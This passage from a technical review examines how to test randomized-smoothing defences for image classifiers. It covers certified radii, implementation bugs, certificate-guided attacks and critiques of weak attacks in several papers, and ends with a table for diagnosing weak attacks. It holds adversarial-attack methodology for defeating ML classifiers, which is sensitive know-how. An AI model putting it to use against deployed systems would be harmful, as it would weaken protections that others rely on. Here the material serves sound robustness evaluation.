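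A linear base classifier provides a test with a known answer. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves its decisions unchanged and that the certified radius is the exact distance from the image to the decision boundary, so an adversarial image always exists just beyond the radius. An attack program that fails to find one at 1.05 times the radius has a bug or bad settings. A pass is less conclusive, because a linear model's gradients point the same way on every noisy copy, unlike a neural network's.

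### A success inside the certified radius

If the smoothed classifier returns a wrong class for an image inside a correct certified radius, the code, the sampling or the arithmetic is at fault. An abstention there is consistent with the certificate. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can force abstentions slightly inside the radius by making the vote nearly even. With a flat boundary and σ = 0.5, the classifier abstains on about half of queries at a distance of 0.21 inside the boundary when it uses n = 100 noise samples, and at 0.0065 when n = 100,000.

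A few real violations can occur by chance. With α = 0.001, the procedure may issue up to ten false certificates on average over the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set. The tester can certify the original image again and take a new vote on the attacked one, both with fresh noise. This usually removes violations caused by chance but not those caused by bugs.

A likely bug is adding the noise or the perturbation in the wrong units. Many networks first standardise each pixel by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Salman and colleagues put this step inside the network so that the noise and the perturbation stay in the original pixel units. If a program adds the noise after standardising, and the standard deviation is 0.25, the image gets a quarter of the intended noise and every certified radius is four times too large. The same mistake in the attack cuts its budget to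 a quarter and makes the classifier look more robust than it is, without producing a contradiction that would expose the mistake.

### Using certificates to guide and grade an attack

*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the certificates of smoothed classifiers to attack them. The attack follows the gradient that closes the gap between the two leading classes. It takes steps longer than the current certified radius, because no image within that radius can have a different class. Once the class has changed, every image within the new image's own certified radius also gets a wrong class, so the attack can move back towards the original by almost that distance and still succeed.

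The size of a successful perturbation is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial image, and the certified radius is a lower bound. If the certified radius is 0.40 and an attack succeeds at 0.50, the nearest adversarial image is between 0.40 and 0.50 away. Cullen and colleagues report the gap as a percentage of the certified radius. In this example, the gap is 25%. This measure gives more information about each image than a pass or fail at one fixed radius.

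The median perturbation their attack found was smaller than those from the alternatives they tried, by 11% on handwritten digits, 12% on CIFAR-10 and 52% on ImageNet. But it succeeded on fewer ImageNet photographs than PGD did, so some of the 52% difference could come from failing on harder images. They describe Cohen and colleagues' attack as the only earlier one on certified models at test time, but this overlooks SmoothAdv.

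A certificate can also measure how decisively an attack succeeded. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) certify the attacked image and use the certified radius as the attack's strength. Their method, PARADE, looks for whole regions of adversarial images and takes a point near the middle. On five networks, individual PGD attacks averaged 16% to 48% of PARADE's strength. All of these attacks used the base network's gradients, so the results don't show how PARADE compares with SmoothAdv.

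### A defence that kept 60% accuracy under seven steps

Nemcovsky, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothed Inference for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, used smoothing to raise measured robustness rather than to certify it. They started from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with random noise in its weights and took a vote over up to 512 noisy runs. The best version kept about 60% accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, nearly 12 percentage points above the best earlier result in their comparison.

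In their main test, Nemcovsky and colleagues appear to have taken gradients from the base network, one random draw at a time. They separately define an "expectation PGD" that uses several samples per step, and in a figure comparing the attacks, they describe averaging over eight samples only for that attack and for SmoothAdv. In an appendix, they also assume that the attacker sees one noise draw at a time. If so, the main test used seven backward passes per image, while Salman and colleagues used up to 2,560.

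Another problem with the comparison is that Nemcovsky and colleagues describe SmoothAdv as averaging the network's outputs before the softmax, but Salman and colleagues' formula averages the probabilities after it. By the printed formulas, "expectation PGD" is the real SmoothAdv, apart from a constant factor that does not affect the gradient of cross-entropy. Nemcovsky and colleagues found the attack they labelled SmoothAdv weaker than the others at every computing budget, but this is not evidence against the attack that Salman and colleagues proposed.

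To check for misleading gradients, the researchers also attacked a second network of the same type and transferred the resulting images to the smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier's accuracy on these images was 58% when the source network was not smoothed and 59% to 60% when it was. They take this as evidence that randomness was not merely hiding the gradient, but the evidence is weak because the source network had the same kind of random weights and could have had the same noisy gradients. The direct attack left related versions of the defence at 53% to 56%, so access to the target's own gradients helped surprisingly little.

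Their other black-box test is more worrying. NAttack, which estimates a search direction from outputs alone, cut the accuracy of an ordinary adversarially trained network to 33.1%, while seven-step PGD had left it at 39.1%. Randomness can't explain PGD's weaker result, because that network had none, so seven steps were probably too few. A smoothed version scored 51.6% against NAttack with eight votes and 55.9% against PGD with 512 votes, though the smaller number of votes may explain part of the difference. They did not report NAttack results for the version that scored 60%.

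No certificate can guarantee a robust accuracy of at least 60% against changes as large as the attack allowed. With 512 votes and input noise of 0.01, one of the settings that gave about 60%, the procedure could certify an ℓ2 radius of about 0.02 at most, while the attack allowed changes of ℓ2 length 1.74. The 60% figure is an upper bound from a weak attack, and the true robust accuracy could be much lower.

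### When randomness obstructs the search

Maho and colleagues tested smoothing as a deployed defence, with an attacker who sees only the predicted class. They ran three black-box attacks on 200 ImageNet photographs, with up to 2,000 queries for each. The successful perturbations were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii.

We cannot conclude that the smoothed classifier is 30 times as robust as its certificate. Cohen and colleagues' white-box attack on a different ImageNet network succeeded on more than half of the photographs at twice the certified radius, even with a poorly chosen loss. Maho and colleagues also found that using fewer votes made the defence harder to beat. The number of votes does not change g, so this resistance must come from random answers disrupting the attacker's search for the boundary. However, using few votes also helps an attacker who resubmits the same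 image until the classifier makes a mistake.

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) examine how much of a defence's apparent robustness comes from randomness obstructing the attack. The diffusion defence they test adds noise to an image, removes it with a generative model and classifies the result, using one random draw per query. On CIFAR-10, it kept 71.9% accuracy under PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT. When they used the same fixed randomness for the attack and the test, accuracy fell to 23.7%.

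They argue that EOT is a transfer attack, because it optimises against an average and the defence then uses a single new draw. Perturbations made for two different draws had an average correlation of 0.08. EOT raised the correlation with the best perturbation for a given draw to only 0.17.

This argument does not apply to a smoothed classifier that averages 100,000 votes. The average is itself the target there, so a low correlation with any single draw is expected. If the gradient at each draw is a common direction plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.08 between draws means that even the exact average direction would have a correlation of only about 0.29 with a single draw. By the same rough calculation, averaging about six samples would give a correlation of 0.17, so more samples would probably have helped.

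Fixing the noise can still help diagnose a failed attack. The tester can build a classifier from a fixed set of, say, 64 noise draws, then attack and score it on those same draws. The gradient of its loss is exact, so sampling error cannot explain a failure. If the attack beats this classifier but fails on fresh noise, it probably used too few draws. If it fails on both, the loss, step size or number of steps may be at fault. Fixing the noise doesn't guarantee a strong attack, though. Lucas and colleagues fixed it in another test of diffusion purification, with a different attack, and accuracy fell only from 88% to 67%.

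Yuezhang and Wei also found that an ordinary network's accuracy drops abruptly as a perturbation turns from a random direction towards an adversarial one. An attack can therefore improve its direction for some time before accuracy changes. The average vote share on fresh noise is a more sensitive measure of progress and is worth recording alongside accuracy.

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) applied smoothing to models that predict where a vehicle will go. It averaged predictions over 20 noisy copies of the vehicle's past movements and attacked with PGD. For one model and dataset, at the largest perturbation limit of 1 metre, smoothing cut the average prediction error from 2.95 to 1.43 metres.

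Schumann and colleagues do not say whether the attack's gradients passed through the smoothing, and some of the results suggest that they did not. In one experiment, the error was 1.51 metres when perturbations were limited to 0.25 metres and 1.43 metres when the limit was 1 metre. A larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so an attack that optimised well against the smoothed model should never do worse with it. In another setting, the error was 6.58 metres without an attack and 5.72 metres under the largest one, so the attack improved the predictions. Schumann and colleagues present the weaker link between attack size and error as a benefit of smoothing. Attacks aimed at the unsmoothed model would also explain it, and without certificates there is no lower limit on robustness to compare the results with.

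### Finding the cause of a weak attack

The table lists signs of trouble and ways to tell their possible causes apart. Several causes can occur together, so it helps to change one setting at a time and use the same images throughout.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The attack's loss rises on fresh noise, but the right class keeps its votes | Wrong objective | Score the images under both G and g. Then change only the loss and see whether the vote share falls |
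| Averaging many small-batch gradients at one image gives a different direction from one very large batch | Bias | Average more small batches. The difference shrinks if variance caused it and persists if bias did. Dropping the logarithm should remove the plug-in bias |
| Two independent batches at the same image give nearly unrelated gradients | Variance | Double m. The cosine between the batches should rise, and the vote share after the attack should fall |
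| The right class has a probability near 1 on almost every copy, and the gradients are tiny or exactly zero | Saturated softmax | Attack the mean-logit margin with the same m and T. If the vote share starts to fall, the softmax was blocking the gradient |
| The image fools the network on the attack's own noise draws but not on new ones | Overfitted noise | Draw fresh noise at every step with the same m. The difference between old and new draws should shrink |
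| The loss on fresh noise is still rising at the last step | Too few steps | Double T without changing m or the step size. If accuracy falls, keep doubling |
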